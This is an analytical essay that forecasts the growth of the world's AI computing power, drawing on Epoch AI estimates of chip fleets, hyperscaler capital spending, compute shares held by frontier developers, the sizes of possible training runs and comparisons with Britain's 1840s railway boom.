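Nvidia often tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among companies using estimates by analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. By these estimates, Meta accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up 88% of that revenue, so Meta's share of data-centre sales was about 11%. Microsoft's was about 21%, and Amazon's and Google's were about 8% each.

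Epoch AI lacked up-to-date estimates of companies' shares of Nvidia's data-centre sales for most of 2025, so it checked the older shares against the companies' capital spending. Meta's 11% share came to about $12.7 billion in the year to January 2025, or 32% of Meta's 2024 capital spending. The same share of Nvidia's roughly $200 billion in data-centre sales in 2025 would be $22 billion, or 30% of Meta's capital spending that year. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that Nvidia's part of Meta's budget had shrunk while Meta was expanding mainly for AI. It therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%, which puts Nvidia at about 36% of Meta's spending.

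The evidence for this change is weak, because a burst of construction could also have reduced Nvidia's share of the budget. When Epoch AI tried to estimate Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it still got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. But the change is small. Two percentage points of Nvidia's sales in the first nine months of 2025 is about 120,000 H100e, or 5% of the 2.3 million that Epoch AI thinks Meta owned at the end of the year. More importantly, nobody can use these ownership estimates to test whether AI's share of Meta's spending rose, because Epoch AI assumed that it did.

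Hyperscalers also pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do, according to SemiAnalysis, so Epoch AI credits them with 3–6% more chips than their share of Nvidia's revenue would imply.

CoreWeave's fleet is easier to estimate because the company has disclosed both its chip count and its power capacity, which were 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. Epoch AI uses such figures to work out the power needed per chip, then converts CoreWeave's later power disclosures into chip counts. If the estimated chips rented for $2–3 an hour and were busy 80% of the time, they would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. No hyperscaler publishes enough to check an estimate against revenue in this way.

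By these methods, Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. CoreWeave owned about 850,000 and Elon Musk's xAI about 550,000. The five hyperscalers' combined share had risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, according to Epoch AI.

### How fast the total is growing

Manufacturers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, which roughly tripled the total to 20 million (12 to 16 million of them running).

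*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. An Epoch AI estimate from early 2026 had put the growth at 3.3 times a year, but it started in 2022 and so included the surge after ChatGPT's release. After two years, quarterly sales of computing power would be 1.7 times as large at the older rate as at the newer one.

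Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recently began shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell.

If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, manufacturers will sell about 33 million H100e this year and will have sold 53 million in total. Subtracting the last one or two quarters of sales leaves 33 to 42 million running at the end of December. TPUs are a fast-growing part of the total. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100e, more than it shipped in the first nine months of 2025. Alphabet's capital spending won't cover all of these TPUs, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of them directly from Broadcom.

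H100e counts only rated speed, so it may also understate how much more useful the newest chips are. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×.

### Why computing power grew faster than spending

Three things determine how fast new capacity grows:

growth in new capacity = growth in capital spending × growth in the share spent on AI chips × growth in computing power per dollar

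In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, new computing capacity grew more than spending and chip improvements would imply. Hyperscalers' capital spending grew by a factor of about 1.7, and the computing power AI chips provide per dollar has historically grown by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Multiplying the two gives 2.2, but new capacity grew by a factor of 2.7, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 unexplained.

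A natural explanation is that AI took a larger share of the budget. An increase from 45% to 55% would be enough. The assumptions behind AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* imply a slightly bigger shift, with AI servers rising from 44% of spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2024 to 57% in 2025, and from 55% to 70% at Microsoft alone. But the forecast dates from April 2025, so its figures for that year are guesses.

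Epoch AI's sales data allow a more direct test because they list units sold and a typical price for each chip. The table totals these figures for the first nine months of each year, the latest period with complete data.

| January–September | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on AI chips | $73 billion | $135 billion | 1.8 times |
| Computing power sold | 3.4 million H100e | 9.7 million H100e | 2.8 times |
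| Average cost per H100e | $21,500 | $14,000 | 1.5 times as much per dollar |

Most of the missing growth came from better hardware. Computing power per dollar improved by about 1.5 times, well above the historical 1.3, while spending on chips grew only slightly faster than capital spending. Even that small difference may result from the data using a price of $25,000 for every H100, since Epoch AI puts the average price in 2024 at about $28,000. At the higher price, spending on chips grew by 1.7 times, the same as capital spending, and better hardware accounts for all of the missing growth.

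The table leaves out buildings, power equipment and networks, so AI's share of capital spending could still have risen through those. It also covers all buyers worldwide, not only hyperscalers. But the data give little reason to think that a shift of budgets towards chips was the main cause.

The improvement was large because Blackwell replaced Hopper in 2025. At Epoch AI's prices, an H100 costs $25,000 per H100e and a B200 about $14,600. Google's cost fell by a larger proportion, from about $13,600 with its TPU v5e to $4,400 with the v6e. But cost does not fall with every new chip. The B300, which made up most of Nvidia's sales by late 2025, costs about $17,000 per H100e, more than the B200, because buyers are mostly paying for extra memory. A forecaster who applies a factor of 1.3 to every year will therefore underestimate the improvement when a new generation arrives and overestimate it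 in between.

### Paying more for the same equipment

Rising component prices can cancel some or all of the improvement. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its original 2026 spending forecast to higher component prices. Without that amount, the forecast would have been $165 billion, which is 40% more than the company spent in 2025 rather than 61% more. More than a third of the planned increase therefore covers higher prices rather than additional equipment.

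The market-research firm TrendForce expects the same problem in 2027. In October 2026 it forecast that nine large cloud companies (the five hyperscalers and four Chinese firms) would increase their capital spending by 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. It had previously forecast 50%. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) reports that TrendForce raised its forecast because of higher prices for complete systems, component shortages, and suppliers that want payment in advance. The extra ten percentage points amount to about $96 billion. If TrendForce's reasons are right, little of that money would add computing power in 2027, although the prepayments should bring equipment later.

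Spending on AI servers can grow much faster than the number shipped. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, but shipments to rise by only about 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The average price of a server would therefore rise by about 41%.

Part of that comes from more powerful servers rather than inflation. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by 32% in 2026, while the computing power sold has been multiplying by 2.5 each year. If both figures are right, the average server would need nearly twice the computing power of last year's. Shipments alone, like revenue, are therefore a misleading measure of growth in computing power.

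Reported sales growth also reflects a mix of higher revenue per machine and more machines sold. The research firm IDC reported that revenue across the whole server market was 52% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but unit sales were only 15% higher. Dell, by contrast, said its AI server revenue had doubled mainly because it sold more machines, with higher prices contributing less.

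A reasonable estimate is that the computing capacity added in 2027 will be 1.6 to 2.5 times the capacity added in 2026. The low figure assumes that capital spending grows by 60% and a dollar buys no more computing power than in 2026. The high figure assumes that spending on AI servers grows by more than 90%, as TrendForce expects, and that computing power per dollar improves by the usual 1.3 times. The arrival of Rubin makes the upper half of the range more likely, but the memory shortage could keep growth in the lower half.

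### Meta's 2026 budget in chips

Meta is the easiest hyperscaler to convert from dollars into computing power, because it mostly buys Nvidia's chips and has no warehouses. Besides the company's guidance, the conversion needs two numbers:

H100e bought = capital spending × share spent on AI servers ÷ server cost per H100e

AI 2027 put Meta's share at 50% in 2024 and assumed 54% for 2025. Epoch AI cites prices of $44,000–49,000 per GPU for racks of Nvidia's GB200, or about $17,500–19,500 per H100e. Apple reportedly paid $51,000–55,000 per GPU for the newer GB300, or about $20,000–22,000 per H100e. The low case below adds roughly 10% to Apple's price for more expensive components. The high case assumes that Meta gets many Rubin chips before the end of the year.

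| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending | $135 billion | $140 billion | $145 billion |
| Share spent on AI servers | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| Server cost per H100e | $24,000 | $19,000 | $15,000 |
| H100e bought in 2026 | 2.5 million | 4.1 million | 6.3 million |

The high case is two and a half times the low one, and hardly any of that difference comes from the range in Meta's spending guidance. Knowing Meta's exact spending would barely improve the estimate, while a list of what the money bought would help far more.

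Meta's past spending gives a rough check. The company aimed to have computing power equal to 600,000 Hopper GPUs by the end of 2024. If it reached that target, it added about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in 2025, or one for every $42,000 of capital spending, including buildings. At the same rate, $140 billion would buy 3.3 million H100 equivalents.

CoreWeave provides another check. Early in 2026 it planned to spend $30–35 billion and add about 850 megawatts. That much power could run 730,000 H100e if CoreWeave matched the computing power per megawatt of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, or 950,000 if all the chips were B300s. CoreWeave would therefore pay between $32,000 and $48,000 per H100e, and Meta's budget would buy 2.9 to 4.4 million H100e at those rates. Both checks suggest that the middle case is plausible but perhaps a little high.

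In the middle case, Meta would own about 6.4 million H100e at the end of the year, up from 2.3 million, though some of the new chips would not yet be installed. The total excludes chips Meta rents from cloud companies. If Meta spends part of the 2026 budget on deposits for 2027 deliveries, as TrendForce's forecast suggests, the low case becomes more likely.

### How much the lifetime of chips matters

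Suppose the computing power that companies buy grows by a factor G every year. If they bought an amount A this year, they bought A/G last year and A/G² the year before. A fleet whose owners retire chips after three years is the sum of those three purchases:

three-year fleet = A × (1 + 1/G + 1/G²)

A six-year fleet contains three more years of purchases. They are the same sum again, but each term is smaller by a factor of G³. The six-year fleet is therefore (1 + 1/G³) times as large as the three-year one, which gives:

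three-year fleet ÷ six-year fleet = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/G³)

| Yearly growth in purchases (G) | Three-year fleet, compared with six-year | Four-year fleet, compared with six-year | Part of purchases that only replaces old chips, three-year life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 96% | 99% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 94% | 98% | 6% |
| 1.3 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 100% |

At recent growth rates, the debate over whether chips last three years or six concerns only about 5% of the world's computing power. The effect is also small in Epoch AI's sales data, where the chips from 2022 add up to about 280,000 H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the total would have fallen by 1.4%. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its estimates, but so far this has made little difference.

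The assumed service life will matter if growth slows. If spending on chips stopped growing and each dollar kept buying 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, G would be 1.3. After several years of that, a fleet whose chips last three years would have less than 70% of the computing power of one whose chips last six. If hardware stopped improving too, it would have half.

### If spending levels off or halves

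The formula applies to a fleet that has grown at the same rate for years, so it doesn't cover the path from today's boom to a slowdown, which the next table shows. The table starts from sales of 0.3 million H100e in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023, 5.3 million in 2024, 13 million in 2025 and a projected 33 million in 2026. From 2027, annual spending on chips either stays at its 2026 level or falls to half of it and stays there. Computing power per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.3 each year. The figures are millions of H100e that manufacturers have sold and owners have not retired, ignoring installation time.

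| End of year | Level spending, six-year life | Level spending, three-year life | Halved spending, six-year life | Halved spending, three-year life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 53 | 51 | 53 | 51 |
| 2027 | 96 | 89 | 74 | 67 |
| 2028 | 151 | 132 | 102 | 82 |
| 2029 | 222 | 171 | 137 | 86 |
| 2030 | 311 | 223 | 179 | 111 |

Installed computing power keeps growing in every case. Even if spending halves in 2027, computing power nearly doubles by the end of 2028 with chips that last six years, and grows by about 60% with chips that last three. A fall in capital spending would therefore hurt chip makers well before it reduced the world's AI computing power.

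If chips last three years, owners will retire the large number they bought in 2026 in 2029. Replacing that computing power would cost about 46% of what they paid in 2026, because newer chips do more per dollar. Owners can afford this and still expand if spending has stayed level, but if it has halved, replacement takes 91% of the budget and the fleet grows by only 4% that year. If chips last six years, owners don't have to replace them until 2032, when doing so would cost 21% of the original price.

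These results depend on hardware continuing to improve. If a dollar bought no more computing power in later years than in 2026, and spending halved, a fleet with a three-year life would peak at 66 million H100e in 2028 and fall to about 50 million in 2029. A fleet with a six-year life would still reach 112 million in 2030. The world's computing power shrinks only if spending falls, hardware lives are short and new hardware stops improving.

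How long chips stay in use would also depend on why spending slowed. Owners would run old chips for longer if companies couldn't raise money but customers still wanted computing power. If demand had collapsed instead, rents would fall and owners would switch off chips, starting with the least efficient. The three-year columns are therefore a better guide to a collapse in demand than to a shortage of finance.

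### How AI 2027's forecast has fared

In AI 2027's compute forecast, Romeo Dean instead started from the capacity of the factories that make advanced memory and package chips together, which he expected to let chip production grow by a factor of 1.65 a year. With chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient each year, he expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

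| | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Epoch AI's data, or a projection from them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.9 million sold |
| Added in 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million sold |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million sold, 33–42 million running |

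Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only about 10% below the number of chips sold, but partly because two errors cancelled. He started from a higher total than Epoch AI's data support, then expected it to roughly double when it nearly tripled. The comparison isn't exact, because he measured chip speed slightly differently and Epoch AI's data leave out some older chips. He also counted available computing power, which could mean chips sold or chips running. If he meant chips running, his forecast was somewhat too high.

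Dean also estimated the companies' 2025 spending from their announced budgets, which came to $320 billion for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. They actually spent $416 billion, although that total includes some leases. He expected them to pay $20,000–23,000 per H100e for AI servers, but the GB200 prices that Epoch AI cites work out at less than $20,000. Both errors made his forecast too low.

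He did worse on individual companies. His figures imply that xAI would have about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate, because he expected it to spend $30 billion on AI servers that year. For Google, they imply about 4 million, compared with Epoch AI's 5 million, and for Meta, 2.7 million, compared with 2.3 million. World totals are easier to forecast because a chip that one company does not buy usually goes to another.

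Dean's forecast of 100 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2027 looked extreme when he made it. If new capacity grows by 1.6 to 2.5 times in 2027, manufacturers will have sold 106 to 135 million by then. Assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, about 90 to 107 million will be running.

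## From installed computing power to frontier training runs

The 90 to 107 million H100e that may be running at the end of 2027 include every AI chip in the world, and many will run ad-selection systems or small models. A forecast of frontier training therefore also depends on the share of chips that goes to the leading developers and the share of their compute that they use for a single run.

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power each of the five best-equipped developers used at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented it.

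| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's figures for its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
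| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX's statements about its Memphis data centres |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide if chips take one quarter to install. If they take two quarters, the world total falls to 12 million, but Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, so the five developers' share rises only to about 47%.

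### How Epoch AI gets these numbers

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate how many chips this represents, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia models in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. Including its share of other computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, while a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.5 H100s. So 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million H100e if OpenAI had only H100s, or 2.3 million if it had only GB200s. The estimate of 1.74 million reflects a mixture. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 is similar, at 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for 2024, with estimates of about 380,000 and 510,000.

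The Anthropic estimate uses the same approach with worse data. The power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI sent to its investors, and a competitor's estimate may be biased. Epoch AI also has to guess how much of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e on its own, which gives the estimate some independent support. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing as OpenAI in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic having about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, unless Anthropic grew mostly late in the year or paid much less for its chips. The definitions also differ slightly, because Epoch AI's Anthropic figure includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their own customers, while its OpenAI figure probably leaves out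 the equivalent.

For Google, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that the company owned, of which about 3.4 million were running. It then estimates DeepMind's share:

DeepMind's share = (Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud) + (the rest × DeepMind's part of the rest) = (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

Only the 50% comes from Google, whose finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served the Cloud business. It isn't clear whether she was measuring chips, power or money. Epoch AI estimated the other two percentages, with what it describes as significant guesswork, from how much compute Gemini's business customers could plausibly be using and how much DeepMind needed to compete with OpenAI. SemiAnalysis estimated that 40% of all Google's compute went to DeepMind's training and research alone. That would imply a higher total and is hard to reconcile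 with Google's own figure.

The Meta estimate is no better. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs uses about half of Meta's running chips, but calls its own range "vibe-sy". Some analysts said in passing on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs ran the systems that recommend posts and adverts. Earlier that year, Meta said that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but the core business's share includes spending unrelated to AI. If 70% of the total was for AI and 51% was for the core business, recommendation systems could have received as little as 30% of the AI spending.

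The five developers' combined share is less uncertain than the separate estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab. The five would have used about 33% of the world's running compute if both labs had the smallest shares Epoch AI considers plausible, and about 46% if both had the largest. The uncertainty matters much more when comparing DeepMind with OpenAI, because the data can't show which had more compute.

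All five have grown since. By mid-2026, SpaceX's two Memphis sites had about 1.4 million H100e, of which SpaceXAI kept roughly 1.1 million. Anthropic rented most of the rest and gained about 200,000 more from the Indiana campus. These two additions alone would have brought Anthropic's total to about 1.7 million.

### Customers, experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for research and development in 2025, roughly half its computing power, with the rest going to inference. If experiments still took most of the research share, as they had in 2024, less than a quarter of the company's total was left for final training runs, divided among all the models it trained.

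Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives the most detailed official figures. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went on research and development, and Anthropic estimates that less than a third went on serving customers. The company has also published figures for one week in July 2026. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute that week, and research driven by AI systems about 12%. Neither figure separates final training runs from experiments, the division a forecaster most needs.

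These proportions can change quickly because research and serving customers can often use the same hardware. Bogaart and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. A developer short of chips can earn money at once by moving some from research to serving customers. It could also move some back to research before an important release.

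### One run, worked through

Suppose a developer trains a model on 200,000 H100s, about as many chips of that generation as SpaceX has at its first Memphis site. In the 16-bit format that developers have commonly used for training, an H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. If the run lasts 100 days and the chips average 35% of their rated speed:

200,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 35% × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations

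The 35% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, which disputes that training has become vastly more efficient, points out that the fraction of rated speed large runs reach has barely changed. Training partly in 8-bit numbers could raise the total by up to a factor of two.

The run would use about 11% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had given its entire fleet to one run for 100 days, it could have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, but only by turning away every customer and stopping all other research.

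Until this month, outsiders mostly had to guess how close developers came to such limits. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released this year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Some used considerably fewer.

On the assumptions above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 33,000 H100s for 100 days. Those chips represent less than 3% of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. At $2.35 per H100-hour, the price of one-year contracts in March 2026, the run would cost about $190 million, or 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026.

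The disclosure supports only tentative conclusions. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more. According to the same post, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This stage generates a lot of text, and chips usually run far below their rated speed when generating text. If a whole run averaged only 10% of rated speed, 10²⁶ operations would need about 116,000 H100s for 100 days, or a tenth of Anthropic's fleet.

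Other developers may also train larger models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. He also said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed, so estimates of a training run's size based on the size of a fleet may be too high.

### Why a bigger fleet need not mean a bigger run

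Installed capacity limits training compute, but developers can use much less than the limit. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model. A forecaster who assumed that Meta would use the whole cluster would have overestimated the number of chips in that run by a factor of about three.

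Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two explanations for the scarcity of very large runs. A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy most companies' chips for months and force them to connect data centres in different places, which is less efficient. Researchers have also found other ways to improve models, including training them to reason at length before answering. According to the article, xAI is the only company that some people thought had completed a run of that size, though other estimates put the run closer to 10²⁶.

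Capacity is less of an obstacle now than it was then, because the largest developers have several times as many chips. The other explanation still applies. A larger model usually costs more to run for every customer, so a developer with fast-growing demand has a strong reason to prefer a smaller, better-trained one. The developer may also learn more from a hundred experiments than from one run a hundred times as large.

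Anthropic could scale up a 10²⁶ FLOP training run tenfold on its existing chips if its researchers became convinced that the result would justify the cost, and that decision would not show up in capital spending beforehand.

### What better algorithms do to a compute forecast

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. OpenAI's figures also suggest that something other than hardware has sped up. The company measured how well 13 of its base models predicted a fixed sample of its own code, using a score called log-perplexity, for which lower is better. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI's total computing power was already quadrupling every year before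 the change, so its growth is a poor explanation. OpenAI could have given pretraining a larger share of its chips, but the simplest explanation is that its methods improved.

Fast algorithmic progress makes a precise hardware forecast less useful for predicting capabilities. Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same performance each year with a third of the compute needed a year earlier. A twofold error in a forecast of computing power would then equal about eight months of algorithmic progress. That error is serious for someone valuing Nvidia, but it may be small compared with a forecaster's uncertainty about algorithms.

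Algorithms themselves depend on compute, though, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Quadrupling research compute while labour stays the same would make software progress about 1.9 times as fast. Labour here includes work by AI, which also needs chips.

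Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which he says attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. He argues that AI's share falls below half when one accounts for the extra compute Anthropic gave its researchers. The exponents are assumptions, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can barely check either figure. But experiments very likely matter, given how much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

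Hyperscaler spending is therefore better evidence of how much research and customer demand the industry can support than of the size of its largest model. It is an especially poor guide to how many organisations could train a strong model. The 33,000 H100s in the calculation above are about 0.2% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. backslashN thinks this is bad for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold for large developers' models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

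### How long frontier developers can outgrow the industry

Because frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, they can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. Epoch AI illustrates how long this could last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Then:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

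Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Less than a year later, they would need the world's entire supply. Before then, either their growth would have to slow to the industry's rate, or the industry would have to grow faster.

Speeding up growth in purchases of computing power to fourfold a year would be extremely expensive. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power every year, spending would have to roughly triple every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $9 trillion in 2029. Even $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's current annual output. If spending levelled off instead, total compute would grow by only around 40–50% a year at the end of the decade, and developers used to quadrupling their compute every year would have to manage with that slower growth.

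The illustration's starting share is about right. According to Epoch AI's later figures, the two companies had 18% of running compute at the end of 2025, up from roughly 12% a year earlier, so their share grew faster in 2025 than the illustration assumes.

The growth rates look less certain, and small changes in them shift the date considerably. Sales of computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than the assumed tripling. Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing only 3 times a year.

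| Yearly growth, the two developers | Yearly growth, world | Share reaches 40% | Share reaches 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 3 times | mid-2028 | late 2030 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | mid-2027 | late 2028 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | late 2029 | mid-2033 |
| 3 times | 3 times | never | never |

Spending also overstates how much compute the developers are adding, because chips have become more expensive to rent. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5 billion of short-term commitments that cost much more than similar capacity under long contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Its deal with SpaceX costs $15 billion a year for about 280,000 H100e at one Memphis site and an undisclosed share of a second. If that share were small, Anthropic would be paying around $6 per H100e-hour.

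OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's computing power depends on the prices they pay. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic is on course for about $30 billion. Their combined spending would be 3.5 times what it was in 2025, while the world's total computing power is growing about 2.7 times. By a rough calculation, their share would rise from 18% to about 24% if they paid the same per unit of computing power as in 2025, but wouldn't rise at all if they paid 30% more.

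The SpaceX deal also moved chips from one frontier developer to another, so it brought OpenAI and Anthropic closer to their limit as a pair but left the five developers' combined share unchanged. If all five started from that combined share of 38% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled each year, they would need every AI chip in the world by the spring of 2029.

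Money may limit the growth of compute before chip supply does. Anthropic's compute costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. If its compute spending quadrupled annually for two more years, it would rise from $40 billion a year to $640 billion. At 58% of revenue, that would require $1.1 trillion of annual revenue. Its run-rate revenue at the end of October was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The same article reports $451.6 billion of purchase and lease commitments that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. As with Meta's commitments for 2027, the total will probably grow as the dates approach, but Anthropic hasn't yet committed to anything close to fourfold growth every year.

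The headroom argument is therefore right about the direction, but its timing is unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably still have other companies' compute to take over until at least late 2028, and slower revenue growth could extend that into the 2030s.

### How far ahead spending can inform a forecast

Orders and deliveries make capital spending useful for forecasting compute about two years ahead. OpenAI had 11% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If the largest developer has 10–20% at the end of 2027, it will have 9 to 21 million H100e. OpenAI's plans fit this range. Epoch AI reports that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and 12 gigawatts would be about 11 million H100e with its 2025 mix of chips, or more with newer ones.

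The table converts that capacity into a 100-day training run at 35% of 16-bit rated speed.

| Part of the developer's compute in one run | With 9 million H100e | With 21 million H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3% | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 10% | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 30% | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

A reasonable range for the largest run a developer could be carrying out at the end of 2027 is 3 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁸ operations, with a central guess of about 2 × 10²⁷. Uncertainty about hardware changes the estimate by a factor of a little over two, and uncertainty about the developer's choice by a factor of 30. Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to take the lower half of the range seriously, but a developer that found new benefits from scale could reach the upper half within months.

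For 2028, the hardware is also less certain, because companies haven't ordered most of the chips yet. Manufacturers will have sold about 140 million H100e by the end of the year if spending halves that year, and about 340 million if new capacity keeps growing 2.5 times a year. With the same assumptions about shares, the largest run could use from 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁸ operations. For 2029 and later, the accounts contain too few firm orders to narrow that range.

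## What earlier investment booms show

Contracts reveal little about spending after 2028, so forecasters often judge the risk of a collapse from earlier booms, usually Britain's railways in the 1840s and US telecoms in the late 1990s. The hyperscalers have also cut their spending before, though much less sharply.

### Britain's railways in the 1840s

British railway companies needed Parliament's approval before they could force landowners to sell, so the miles Parliament authorised each year show how much railway promoters hoped to build. The estimates in the table come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), by a mathematician who studies financial manias.

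| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue per mile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 2,148 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | – | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 | £1,833 |
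| 1849 | – | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 6,032 | £1,890 |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £1,918 |

According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and had fallen 64% by the end of 1849. But railway spending more than tripled between 1845 and 1847, after share prices had begun to fall.

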